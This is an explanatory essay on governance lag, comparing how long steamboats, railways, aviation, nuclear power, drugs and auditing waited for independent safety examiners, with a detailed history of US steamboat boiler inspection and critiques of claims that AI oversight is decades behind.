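# Why independent safety evaluation tends to arrive decades after a technology is deployed

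## What structural independence and governance lag mean

Independent safety evaluation is the testing, inspection or investigation of a technology by people who answer neither to the companies that sell it nor to the government bodies whose job is to promote it. Companies have usually put a dangerous technology into use first, governments have begun to oversee it some time later, and bodies independent of both have examined it last. The standard examples are steam boilers, medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, which people who worry about artificial intelligence now cite as a warning.

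That claim combines two questions: when oversight began, and when the overseer became independent. Oversight means any outside rule, inspection, licence or investigation concerning safety, whoever carries it out. A ministry that both subsidises and inspects an industry is still overseeing it. An examiner is any person or body that tests, inspects, audits or investigates for safety. Structural independence is an examiner's freedom, secured by rules and not only by good character, from the firms it examines and from bodies charged with promoting the technology. An honest inspector whose department can overrule her does not have structural independence. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, is protected by such a rule: under a law passed by Congress, no other agency or executive official may direct the board's activities.

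### Five tests of independence

Rules of this kind can protect an examiner at five points.

1. **Who appoints the examiner, and who can dismiss it?** The President nominates the five members of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms.
2. **Who pays it?** Under INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), a set of principles for the national audit offices that check government spending, the legislature guarantees an office's money and the executive has no control over it.
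3. **Does its parent body also promote the technology?** The international treaty on nuclear safety obliges member states to separate the regulator's functions from those of any body that promotes nuclear energy.
4. **Who controls its access to evidence?** A national audit office should have direct and unfettered access to every document it needs; an examiner who sees only what the firm chooses to send fails.
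5. **Who controls publication?** A national audit office should decide what its reports contain and when they come out; an examiner whose contract gives the firm a veto fails.

The 2007 principles from INTOSAI, the international organisation of these audit offices, cover every point on the list except promotion. INTOSAI acknowledges in them that no audit office meets all of the provisions. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and an examiner can do well on one test while failing another badly.

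The NTSB spent its first eight years in that position. Congress created it in 1967 as an independent agency within the new Department of Transportation, alongside the federal transport agencies whose work its investigations would involve. According to the encyclopedia article *National Transportation Safety Board*, the department also supplied the board's funding and administrative support until the Independent Safety Board Act of 1975 separated the two.

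American aviation got an accident investigator in 1926, 1967 or 1975, depending on how independent the investigator has to be. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* traces the function to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the Department of Commerce investigated crashes. The country first had an investigator with independent status in 1967, and one outside any department in 1975. Governance lag is the time between a starting event, such as first commercial use, and a governance event, such as the first independent examiner. The term is useful here only if both events and their dates are stated.

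### Where the idea of a lag comes from

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the classic account of this idea in 1922, calling it "cultural lag". He divided culture into a material part (machines, factories, raw materials, goods) and an adaptive part (the customs, laws and institutions people use to adjust to the material part). He hypothesized that in modern societies the machines usually change first and the adjustments follow, sometimes many years later. The delay creates a period of maladjustment, when people live with new machines under rules that haven't yet been adapted to them.

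Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the old common law, an injured worker could sue an employer for negligence. That suited hand tools and small workshops, where accidents were few. As industry grew, employers acquired three powerful defences in court: that the worker had accepted the job's ordinary risks, that the worker's own carelessness had contributed, or that a fellow worker had caused the injury. Workers' compensation laws eventually replaced this system with near-automatic payment, whoever was at fault.

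To measure the lag, Ogburn had to date both the need for workers' compensation laws and their adoption. No state had such a law in force before 1910, and 40 had one by 1920, so he dated adoption to about 1915. He had to estimate when the need arose, because nobody had counted the accidents of the mid-nineteenth century. He applied a 1913 death rate, about one per thousand industrial workers a year, to the 3.5 million men doing industrial work in 1870. That gave 3,500 deaths, and standard ratios of injuries to deaths gave roughly 100,000 disabilities lasting at least four weeks. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws by some point between 1850 and 1870, and that the lag was about half a century. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so ignorance of the remedy cannot explain the lag. One of the causes Ogburn proposed remains convincing: the people who need a change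 are often one class, but the whole society has to agree to it.

The starting date is the weak point because it marks when the law *should* have changed, which is a judgement. Ogburn conceded that in many of his other examples the existence of a lag was a matter of opinion. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the idea fared, attributes its long popularity to the way it let social scientists take sides on a political question while appearing to measure something. Counting from an event such as first commercial use avoids this problem, but it gives only the length of an interval, and someone still has to argue that the interval was too long.

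Ogburn's account doesn't explain why a society that sees the problem coming would not act sooner. The British scholar David Collingridge offered an answer in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but people know too little to justify it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the early ignorance is not just negligence, because a young technology is still changing shape and its effects show only once people have built it into products, deployed it and scaled it up.

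Much of Collingridge's work concerned ways out of the dilemma, though readers often mistake it for a reason to despair. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite him far more than they engage with him. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing designs that people can correct after a mistake. Independent examination fits the same programme, since testing produces knowledge while a technology is still easy to change. But the dilemma also limits early examiners, because before deployment they have less to examine and nobody yet knows which tests matter.

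The newest of the three ideas is the "pacing problem", the subject of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). Ogburn described one side trailing behind the other, but in the pacing problem the two sides move further apart because science speeds up while the institutions of oversight slow down. Legislatures can take up only a few issues in a session, and often wait for a crisis before choosing one. Regulatory agencies must produce more and more analysis to defend each new rule. Courts follow precedent, and a single case can take years.

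The book's opening chapter supports this mostly with individual cases and quotations from experts who feel that the law is behind. It concedes that scholars dispute how much rulemaking has slowed, and why. In one of its best cases, the law was out of date for decades because it was too strict. In 1958, when carcinogens seemed rare, Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon found that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not amend the law until 1996. So a law that has fallen behind does not necessarily give the public too little protection.

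### The objection that "law lags technology" is too vague

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that most new technology creates nothing for the law to catch up with. The law against murder, for example, applies whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she criticizes the image of a race between law and technology because it wrongly treats each as a single thing with a measurable position. The contraceptive pill and nuclear power, to use a comparison from her essay *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), raise very different legal questions.

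She proposes asking which of four problems somebody has in mind. Her examples come mainly from railways and in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

- A new activity may need a special law. Railways were physically dangerous, and Congress passed a safety appliances act for them in 1893.
- Existing law may be uncertain. Lawyers did not know whether an embryo outside the body counted as a person, as property or as something else.
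- An old rule may cover too much or too little. Carriers had a duty to deliver goods to the customer's own premises, which a train cannot do.
- The reason for a rule may have disappeared. Courts presumed that a right to cross someone's land was merely personal unless its holder owned property nearby, which made little sense when the holder was a railway company.

Bennett Moses grants that the race metaphor contains an insight, since new technology does keep producing legal problems. Her objection seriously weakens any general rule that law lags behind technology. It weakens the claim about independent examiners much less, because that claim concerns only the need for one sort of special law. Someone can check whether a country had an independent boiler inspector in a given year without holding any view about law and technology in general.

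*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) is more hostile and argues that the lag story has its history backwards. It describes a recurring pattern in which a breakthrough provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established firms and suppresses experiment. On this view, the common law already has the general tools that new technology requires. Ogburn's accident case counts against that position, because there the common law failed. Even after states had begun to weaken employers' legal defences, between a quarter and a third of the families of married men killed at work received nothing, according to samples from New York and Pennsylvania. One case from a century ago cannot settle the general question, but it does show that existing law can apply to a new technology and still work badly.

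Ogburn, Collingridge and the pacing literature offer reasons why oversight of any kind comes late, but these writers, on either side, say little about independence. A government could overcome all those obstacles and still assign oversight to the department that promotes the industry, so the second delay, before oversight becomes independent, needs its own explanation.

### The claim as people now make it about AI

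The same gap appears in the current argument about AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It says that many industries adopted rigorous third-party oversight only after serious incidents forced them to, and that AI companies should be audited before a catastrophe happens. One of its examples is American drug approval, which became mandatory after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. It cites the Air Commerce Act of 1926 as an exception, because aviation leaders championed the act themselves, believing their industry would not reach its potential unless the federal government raised safety standards. Both examples show when a particular government check became compulsory, not when an independent overseer arrived, and the 1926 act gave crash investigation to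 the Department of Commerce.

Brundage and colleagues' complaints about the current state of AI testing correspond to the five tests. They write that, as of December 2025, outside evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that drew on non-public information. A private evaluator may pass the test that a promoting department fails, because no ministry with a duty to promote AI oversees it, but the company it examines still decides what it gets to see.

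A 2026 report from Failure First, a small research project, estimates that AI safety governance is some 30 to 50 years of institutional development behind aviation, nuclear energy, drug trials and financial auditing. It reasonably attributes the gap to institutional structures, not to the integrity of the people inside them. The estimate is harder to use, because for aviation alone the starting year could be 1926, 1967 or 1975.

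## How long the delay has been, and how the dates chosen change the answer

Most of the technologies in the table below were in commercial use for decades before anyone largely independent examined them. The delay was only about ten years for British railways and 18 for American nuclear power. Each cell names the law or event behind its date, and an asterisk marks a date that a reasonable person could dispute. The last column gives the number of years from first use to public oversight, then the number from first use to the examiner.

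| Technology | First commercial use | First public oversight | First examiner to pass most of the five tests | Years from first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats | 1807: Robert Fulton's Hudson River service | 1838: first federal inspection law | 1852*: salaried federal inspectors | 31 / 45 |
| British railways | 1830*: Liverpool and Manchester Railway | 1840: Railway Regulation Act | 1840*: Board of Trade inspectors | 10 / 10 |
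| US drugs | No usable date | 1906*: Pure Food and Drug Act | 1938*: federal safety review of new drugs | Unknown |
| US cars | 1896*: first batch of Duryea cars | 1901*: Connecticut's speed limit | 1966*: federal vehicle safety agency | 5 / 70 |
| US civil aviation | 1914*: first scheduled airline | 1926: Air Commerce Act | 1938*: Air Safety Board, or 1975: separate NTSB | 12 / 24 or 61 |
| US nuclear power | 1957: Shippingport power station | 1954: licensing under the Atomic Energy Act | 1975: Nuclear Regulatory Commission | −3 / 18 |
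| US company auditing | 1890s*: outside audits become established | 1933*: Securities Act | 2002: Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | About 40 / about 110 |

Some of the starting dates are weak. Medicines were on sale long before the United States existed, so the drugs row has no date of first use to count from. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, five years before the railway in the table. Auditing fits worst because an audit is itself a kind of examination, so its row covers the body that inspects the auditors.

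The examiner dates depend on how strictly one applies the five tests. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the drug reviewers of 1938 relied on tests that manufacturers supplied. The British railway inspectors worked for a government department with wide commercial duties. If the investigator must be separate from the regulator, the railway date moves to 2005, when Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch began work, and the delay grows from 10 years to 175.

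The steamboat row is easier to defend. Fulton's paying service between New York and Albany began on 17 August 1807, according to Physics Today's *First commercial steam-powered boat service* (2015). Under the U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* of 1838, a federal judge appointed the boiler inspectors, but the boat's owner or master paid each of them five dollars an inspection. In 1852 Congress moved inspectors onto government salaries, turned the owners' fees into public revenue and voided any inspection by someone with an interest in the boat. Inspectors could summon witnesses and question them under oath. Publication was the weak point, because owners had to post the safety certificate on board but the inspectors' reports went to customs officials.

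### Aviation under four end dates and two starting dates

Depending on the two events chosen, American aviation waited anywhere from 12 to 72 years.

| End event | Years from first flight (1903) | Years from first scheduled airline (1914) |
|---|---|---|
| 1926: federal oversight begins | 23 | 12 |
| 1938: Air Safety Board | 35 | 24 |
| 1967: NTSB inside the Department of Transportation | 64 | 53 |
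| 1975: NTSB outside any department | 72 | 61 |

*St. Petersburg-Tampa Airboat Line* (Provenzo, 1979) describes the tiny airline that supplies the 1914 date. The airline carried passengers and freight across Tampa Bay from 1 January to 31 March 1914, then stopped. The obvious alternative is the Wright brothers' flight of 1903, which a Florida Historical Marker (1976) on the site also mentions. Starting there adds 11 years to every figure, but in 1903 there were no paying passengers for a government to protect. For a question about commercial use, 1914 is the better choice, although it did not mark the birth of a lasting industry.

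The end dates matter more. The U.S. Congress's *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to investigate crashes and publish their causes. It listed this duty under "Promotion of air commerce", as one of several ways "to foster air commerce", alongside encouraging new airports. Oversight had begun, but the official responsible for investigating crashes was also responsible for promoting the industry.

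Twelve years later, the U.S. *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) set up a three-member Air Safety Board, which most accounts of the delay omit. The President appointed its members and the Senate confirmed them. None could hold a financial interest in aviation, and one had to be a working airline pilot with at least 3,000 hours of scheduled flying. The board investigated accidents, decided how to make its reports public and approved its own investigation expenses. The act also required it to work "independently of the Authority", meaning the Civil Aeronautics Authority, which regulated the airlines.

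But the board sat inside that Authority, which had a dual mandate. An excerpt in Harris's *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)* lists the "encouragement and development" of air transport among the things the Authority had to consider. The board also needed the Authority's approval for its rules on reporting accidents. The board plainly fails the test about promotion but has a good case for passing the other four, so the aviation delay is 24 years if the standard is passing most of the five tests. The more familiar figure of 61 years uses the stricter standard of full separation.

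One reason to prefer the stricter one anyway is that the board lasted only two years. In 1940 President Roosevelt transferred accident investigation to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the regulator itself, arguing that the Air Safety Board was "helpless to take positive steps" to stop accidents from recurring. A count that stops at the *first* independent examiner leaves out any later loss of independence, such as the one in aviation.

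The final break can also be dated in more than one way. The U.S. Congress called the statute the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, but the law dates from 3 January 1975 and the separation took effect on 1 April. The separation rested on a finding that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The President could now remove a board member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

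Federal oversight began 12 years after the first airline, and that separation followed 49 years later. The full 61 years is therefore about five times as long as the government took to begin overseeing aviation.

### The time from an accident to a response

Some recent writing on AI uses "governance lag" to mean a different interval, the time between an accident or a known fault and the regulator's response. This interval can be very short because the regulator may already exist and have the power to act.

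A post from Failure-First (2026), the research project behind the "30 to 50 years" estimate, gives aviation's figure as 4.5 months but mistakenly counts from the second of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the dates in its grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). A Lion Air flight crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash and three days after the second. *Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026), the working paper behind the post, correctly counts from the first.

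Even the corrected figure reflects only when one regulator, the FAA, chose to act. By then, more than 40 countries had imposed temporary bans, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. The length of the delay also depends on the end point chosen, since recertification and wider reform took 20 months by Failure-First's account. Another of the project's pages, *How long does it take for a government to respond*, gives aviation's typical response time as 12 to 36 months, but that is the time needed to approve a new type of aircraft, not to respond to an accident.

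Wedd's comparison with other industries has the same problem. It gives about four months for nuclear power, from the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 to a reactor shutdown that July, and about seven years for drugs, from the first evidence that the painkiller Vioxx endangered the heart to a new federal law. For finance it gives 82 months, from the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 to the start of one banking rule, although Congress had passed the main statute after 22 months. A new statute can be expected to take longer than a temporary shutdown.

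Wedd proposes a Governance Lag Index to make such comparisons more rigorous. It adds up the three gaps between four dates: when someone first documents a fault (T_doc), when a voluntary framework addresses it (T_framework), when a legislature acts (T_enact) and when a regulator can enforce the law (T_enforce).

GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

The middle dates cancel, so the index is a single interval, T_enforce − T_doc, however many stages it includes. The stages don't always come in order. Wedd dates the documentation of Three Mile Island to October 1979, three months after the shutdown that counts as the government's action. To avoid such results, the historical rows start from the accident or first warning, while the AI row starts from the first published description of a vulnerability. A comparable aviation figure would start when someone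 first documented the fault in the aircraft, even if it had not yet killed anyone.

These response times don't show how long independent examination took to arrive. The FAA, which had itself certified the 737 MAX as safe, could ground it within days of the second crash because Congress had built an aviation regulator over the previous century.

### The claim that AI is 30 to 50 years behind

The larger number does concern institutions, so it deserves a closer look. Failure First sets it beside four historical intervals, which it describes as the years each industry took to reach structural independence:

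- Aviation took about 43 years, from the first death in a crash in 1908 to an international standard for accident investigation in 1951.
- Nuclear power took about 38 years, from the first civilian reactor in 1956 to the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994.
- Drugs took about 50 years, from the Nuremberg Code on human experiments in 1947 to the reforms that followed Vioxx in about 2004.
- Finance took about 68 years, from the Securities Act of 1933 to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for auditors.

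The periods in Failure First start with a death, a reactor, an ethics code and a statute, and end with an international standard, a treaty, a loose set of reforms and another statute. The arithmetic is also off, since 1947 to 2004 is 57 years and 1933 to 2002 is 69. Failure First's own dates give a range of 38 to 69 years, so the upper limit of "30 to 50" is too low.

Other defensible dates change the numbers substantially. Counting from the first commercial American nuclear station to the first regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power gives a delay of 18 years, less than half Failure First's figure. In American aviation, the Civil Aeronautics Board still investigated accidents when the 1951 standard arrived, 24 years before the separation that Congress thought necessary.

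The time one industry took to set up independent evaluation doesn't show how long a new industry will need. Failure First suggests that independence usually follows a crisis by 5 to 15 years of institutional development. If so, most of each delay was spent waiting for a crisis rather than building institutions. Congress had little to copy when it wrote rules for steamboat inspectors in 1852, but anyone drafting rules for AI examiners can start from the 1974 statute, clause by clause. They may still fail to get the rules passed, but the years other industries took don't measure how hard that will be.

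Failure First provides a well-supported list of protections that older industries have and AI lacks. Converting that list into "30 to 50 years" adds no information, and people arguing for AI oversight would make a better case without the figure.

### How the cases select themselves

Even with perfect dates, the choice of the seven technologies in the table would still need explaining. They are the cases people cite, largely because something exploded, crashed, poisoned its users or went bankrupt, and a reform followed.

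A memorable disaster can be a poor guide to the underlying danger, as it was with steamboats. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compares deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers with the amount of travel. There were about 0.60 deaths per million person-miles (one person travelling one mile) in 1825 and about 0.12 in 1852, the year of the stronger law. The rate varied from year to year, since one bad explosion could kill dozens, but the trend was downward well before Congress acted.

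Travel grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852. Multiplying Langlois and colleagues' death rates by their mileage figures gives roughly 30 deaths in 1825 and 238 in 1852, so the yearly toll rose eightfold even though a passenger's risk per mile fell by about four fifths. Newspapers and legislators saw the toll, and Langlois and colleagues quote an earlier historian's judgement that "the shock of individual disasters" moved legislatures more than any calculation of relative risk.

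They credit the 1852 law with a dramatic initial drop in explosions but find no such effect from the 1838 law. So that later law probably saved lives, and one like it might have saved more if passed earlier. But builders and engineers were making boilers safer throughout the 45 years before the 1852 law, so the length of a delay is a poor measure of the harm it caused.

Choosing cases by their reforms also leaves out two kinds of technology. The first is those that still have no independent examiner. If an industry has operated for 80 years without one, its delay is at least 80 years, and omitting it makes the typical delay look too short. The second is technologies that got a competent examiner early and never had a famous disaster, which makes them less interesting to write about. Omitting these has the opposite effect. Nobody has counted either group, so the direction of the overall error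 is unknown.

The rows are also not independent of each other. Six of the seven are American, and Langlois and colleagues point out that steamboat regulation became a precedent for later federal intervention. The examiner dates for cars, nuclear power and fully separate accident investigation all fall between 1966 and 1975, although the technologies entered commercial use between 1896 and 1957. Much of the difference between their delays (70, 18 and 61 years) comes from how old each technology was by then. One burst of American reform could explain all three dates, which would make them closer to one observation than to three.

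### What the table can still support

The most reliable comparison in the table is between its two middle columns, first oversight and first largely independent examiner. The gap between them can be measured even for drugs, because it doesn't depend on deciding when a technology began. It is 14 years for steamboats, 21 for nuclear power, 32 for drugs, 65 for cars, 69 for auditing, and either 12 or 49 for aviation. British railways are the only case where the gap is zero, and only if the Board of Trade's inspectors count as largely independent.

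Choosing different dates would shrink some of those gaps. For example, starting the cars row with federal vehicle standards would put both dates in 1966. But the pattern holds even without cars. In several industries, across more than a century, governments oversaw a technology for at least a decade before giving the job to anyone who passed most of the tests.

Nuclear power is the most informative case for that reason. The licensing law came three years before the first commercial station, so the late arrival of an independent regulator cannot be explained by a government that was slow to notice the technology. Britain's railways are evidence against any claim that the delay is inevitable. However, seven hand-picked cases are not enough to establish a typical delay, let alone a date by which AI should have its own independent examiner.

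## Why reliable tests come late, shown by American steamboat boilers

America waited 45 years for largely independent steamboat inspectors, partly because for decades nobody could agree on why boilers exploded. Inspectors need a test that separates safe machines from dangerous ones, whoever pays or appoints them. Evaluators of AI, whose tests are still immature, have a version of the same problem. The knowledge behind a good test often comes from failures, so a machine may have to injure people before anyone can examine it properly.

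### Explosions without an agreed cause

The first deadly explosion came in 1816, nine years after Fulton's first commercial trip, when the *Washington* threw scalding water over its crew near Marietta, Ohio. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters over the next three decades, compared with 45 in the rest of the country. Western boats used high-pressure engines, which were light, cheap and powerful enough to push against the Mississippi's current. Some of the men in charge of these engines had apprenticed for only three months.

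Several states passed inspection laws, but a boat on the lower Mississippi could cross the jurisdictions of ten states. Only Congress could regulate the whole trip, and many of its members doubted that it had the right. In 1824 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gibbons v. Ogden*, a case about a New York steamboat monopoly, that Congress could regulate commerce between states. The *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour the same year, killing 13 people, and a House bill aimed at high-pressure boilers failed soon afterwards. Doubts about Congress's role persisted after the ruling. A congressional report of 1832, quoted in Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, called the choice between high and low pressure a question "with which it is believed Congress have nothing to do", but it also proposed federal boiler inspectors.

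It was far from clear what those inspectors should look for. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, a thesis based on Treasury archives, calls ignorance of the causes "the most retarding factor of all". Engineers and witnesses offered several rival explanations:

- Hot metal broke water down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded.
- Water struck overheated metal or steam and flashed into vapour at enormous pressure.
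- Lightning or some other electrical effect set the boiler off.
- The water fell too low, leaving the iron to overheat and weaken.
- The steam pressure simply exceeded what the iron could hold.

The right precautions depended on which of these theories was correct. If boilers burst because the iron was too weak for the steam, the obvious check was whether the shell could hold somewhat more than its normal pressure. An inspector would learn little from that check if hydrogen was exploding inside the boiler.

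### What the Franklin Institute learned by bursting boilers

On 24 February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* exploded as the boat prepared to leave Memphis, killing perhaps 60 people. The House asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He hired two men to collect information, but boat owners and officers refused to help them. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applying science to the mechanical trades, had started its own inquiry.

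The Franklin Institute had just spent heavily on waterpower research and could afford only to send out questionnaires about boiler explosions. Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham offered federal money for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, listed the experiments needed and estimated that they would cost about $1,500. Historians generally count the funding that followed as the first federal grant for scientific research.

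Between 1831 and 1836 Bache's team experimented with a small boiler fitted with glass to show the water inside, and an iron one three feet long. They burst others on purpose in a quarry outside Philadelphia. They found no sign that water decomposed into hydrogen and oxygen in a boiler. When they injected water into hot, unsaturated steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added, contrary to one popular theory. They also made a boiler explode by feeding steam into it gradually, although western boatmen had believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion.

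The finding that a slow rise in pressure can burst a boiler mattered most for inspection. It meant that a boiler's safety depends largely on its strength under steady pressure, which an inspector can measure in advance. A second team, led by the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

The experiments also exposed a fault in an existing safety device. French law required boilers to carry plugs of an alloy that would melt if the boiler overheated. The Institute found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the plug, changing the alloy and making it less reliable. To prevent this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a tube that exposed it to the heat but not the pressure. An inspector who checked only that a plug was in place would have approved a device that might not work.

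The Institute sent Congress its main report in 1836 and recommended that the government inspect and certify boilers, set minimum standards and punish violations. According to Invention & Technology, Congress was not interested. The findings also reached few people who worked on the rivers. Langlois and colleagues write that the report had a print run of only 500 copies, apart from the version in the Institute's own journal.

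### An inspection law without a test

In January 1838, at President Van Buren's urging, the Senate passed a steamboat bill, but the House did not act on it. On 25 April the *Moselle*, reputedly the fastest boat on the water, exploded near Cincinnati. Nobody knows how many people died. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, gives 81, and Langlois and colleagues give 151. Explosions on the *Oronoko* and the *Pulaski* that spring killed more than 100 people each. The House then acted, and the bill became law on 7 July. White argues that the law came from a fear of sudden, random death rather than a change in Americans' view of regulation.

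The five tests of independence show how little the act protected its inspectors.

A judge appointed the inspectors and swore them to impartiality, but only after a boat's owner or master had applied for an inspection. The act did not specify who could remove a bad inspector.

**Pay.** The owner's $5 fee was an inspector's only income from the work.

The act meets the promotion criterion because the judges had no duty to promote steamboats. It also barred from inspecting anyone with an interest in making boilers or engines, but not people with an interest in the boats.

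**Evidence.** Inspectors went aboard when an owner called them. They had no power to arrive unannounced or to question witnesses.

The inspector gave both copies of the certificate to the owner or master, who had to post one on the boat and deliver the other to a customs officer. An inspector who thought a boiler unsafe had no duty to tell anyone else, and the act did not bar the owner from trying a different inspector.

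The U.S. Congress also gave the inspectors no test to apply. The act required a "thorough examination" of the boilers every six months and a certificate stating whether the inspector thought they were sound, but it did not specify a pressure, an instrument or a standard for failure.

Within two years the Senate Committee on Commerce had concluded that the system was not working. Its March 1840 report describes inspectors who issued certificates without boarding the boat, on the master's word that everything was in order. The law did not punish them for it. Their behaviour is unsurprising, since they depended on owners for each fee.

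But the committee also described defects that even an honest inspector could not have seen from outside. Boilermakers weakened boilers by punching rivet holes cold and forcing in rivets that did not line up. Some boiler iron was said to be seven or eight times as strong as other iron of the same thickness and apparent quality. The committee called hydrostatic pressure "the only practicable mode of testing" a boiler's strength. The inspector fills the boiler with water, then pumps in more until the pressure exceeds the working level. Water barely compresses, so it stores little energy, and a weak boiler leaks or splits instead of exploding. The law did not require this test, so inspectors seldom or never used it.

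One of the act's few technical rules may have been dangerous. It required the crew to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down. On most boats of the time, the main engine drove the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped when the boat did. The committee warned that venting steam without adding water would lower the water level faster and expose hot metal. This objection was sensible, but the committee's account of what happened next included spray turning instantly into steam when it met overheated vapour, a theory the Franklin Institute had refuted four years earlier.

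### What Congress changed in 1852

The committee proposed that inspectors earn more, serve fixed terms, receive their pay through the customs collector, and test boilers at three times working pressure. Congress did not act for another 12 years. When it did, working steamboat engineers helped, and many western owners supported a new inspection system.

Langlois and colleagues report that the owners had their own reasons, including wanting the government to pay for inspection. The owners only partly succeeded, because the act still charged each boat between $20 and $35 a year. They also persuaded Congress to drop an 1838 rule that treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner proved otherwise.

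Under the Act of 1852 the President appointed nine supervising inspectors with the Senate's advice. Local inspectors earned a fixed salary of $200 to $2,000, depending on the district, and lost their posts if they accepted any other fee. The Treasury Secretary could remove them for neglect. An inspector who knowingly signed a false certificate risked six months in prison. If inspectors refused a certificate, the owner could no longer seek one from another board without first fixing the faults.

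The U.S. Congress also required the inspectors to test every high-pressure boiler each year at a hydrostatic pressure one and a half times its permitted working pressure. For a new boiler of standard size and good iron, the limits were 110 pounds per square inch in use and 165 in the test. The Treasury had to supply instruments of uniform construction, so that a boiler would get the same result in Pittsburgh as in New Orleans.

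A boiler that is strong when cold can still fail if the crew let the water run low, and the act dealt with that danger separately. Inspectors examined and licensed engineers and pilots. Boats had to be able to feed water to their boilers while standing still, and inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach.

The system covered only boats that carried passengers, and it had no central head. In 1855 a Treasury agent complained that a body with nine heads was as much a monster as a body with none. Pressures were also harder to control than the act implied. Bernhardt found that boats usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds, which was above the highest test pressure in the law, and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170.

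### The accident record from 1825 to 1860

Langlois and colleagues tried to measure whether either act made travel safer. They combined directories of lost ships with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year from 1825 to 1860. This gave them annual rates of explosions and deaths per million person-miles, which they analysed with an equation of this form:

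log(rate) = a + b × year + c × log(fleet age) + d × log(people per boat) + g × R

R is 0 up to 1852 and 1 from 1853. The other terms allow for the general trend, the wear on old boilers and the crowding on larger boats, so g measures how far the rate shifted once the new law was in force. For explosions g was -1.049 and for deaths it was -1.755. Because the rates are in logarithms, the percentage change is e^g − 1, where e is about 2.718. That gives falls of about 65% in explosions and 83% in deaths.

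Those figures are imprecise. The reported t-statistics imply 95% ranges of roughly 34% to 81% for explosions and 42% to 95% for deaths, even assuming each year is independent of the last. In the raw data, explosions averaged about 0.0087 per million person-miles in the eight years to 1852 and 0.0023 in the eight years after, a large fall that includes the general trend.

A similar variable for the 1838 act was never statistically significant, and Langlois and colleagues left it out of their published results. The raw explosion rate more than halved between 1833–37 and 1839–43, but it was already falling steeply before 1838, so the trend can account for the drop. With only 36 annual figures, a small benefit could easily have gone undetected. Despite its criticism, the Senate committee thought the act had "undoubtedly contributed, in some degree, to the public security". Nobody has detected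 an effect, but the act may still have had one.

### The challenge to Burke's history

The best-known account of these laws is John Burke's article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). Burke argues that an unregulated industry failed to protect its passengers, and that public outrage and informed scientists gradually overcame the belief that owners' self-interest was enough. Langlois and colleagues object that this leaves out the long fall in risk per mile before 1852, in which explosions fell about tenfold, even more than deaths.

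They attribute most of this to small improvements by craftsmen, such as more accurate machining. They also suggest that boats with fewer owners had better supervision. That second explanation doesn't fit the early years, because the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24% in 1830 to 32% in 1840 before it fell.

The evidence from Langlois and colleagues undermines the idea that boilers were becoming steadily more dangerous until Congress stepped in, but it doesn't show that passengers could safely have waited for the industry to improve. They projected the old trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the 1852 law. The projected explosion rate for 1860 was about 0.0037, still well above the actual rate of 0.0022 in 1853. If the projection is right, boats were safer in the law's first year than they would have been seven years later without it. Burke had good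 reason to think the second law mattered, even though he was wrong about the trend.

### Why the figures cannot isolate independence

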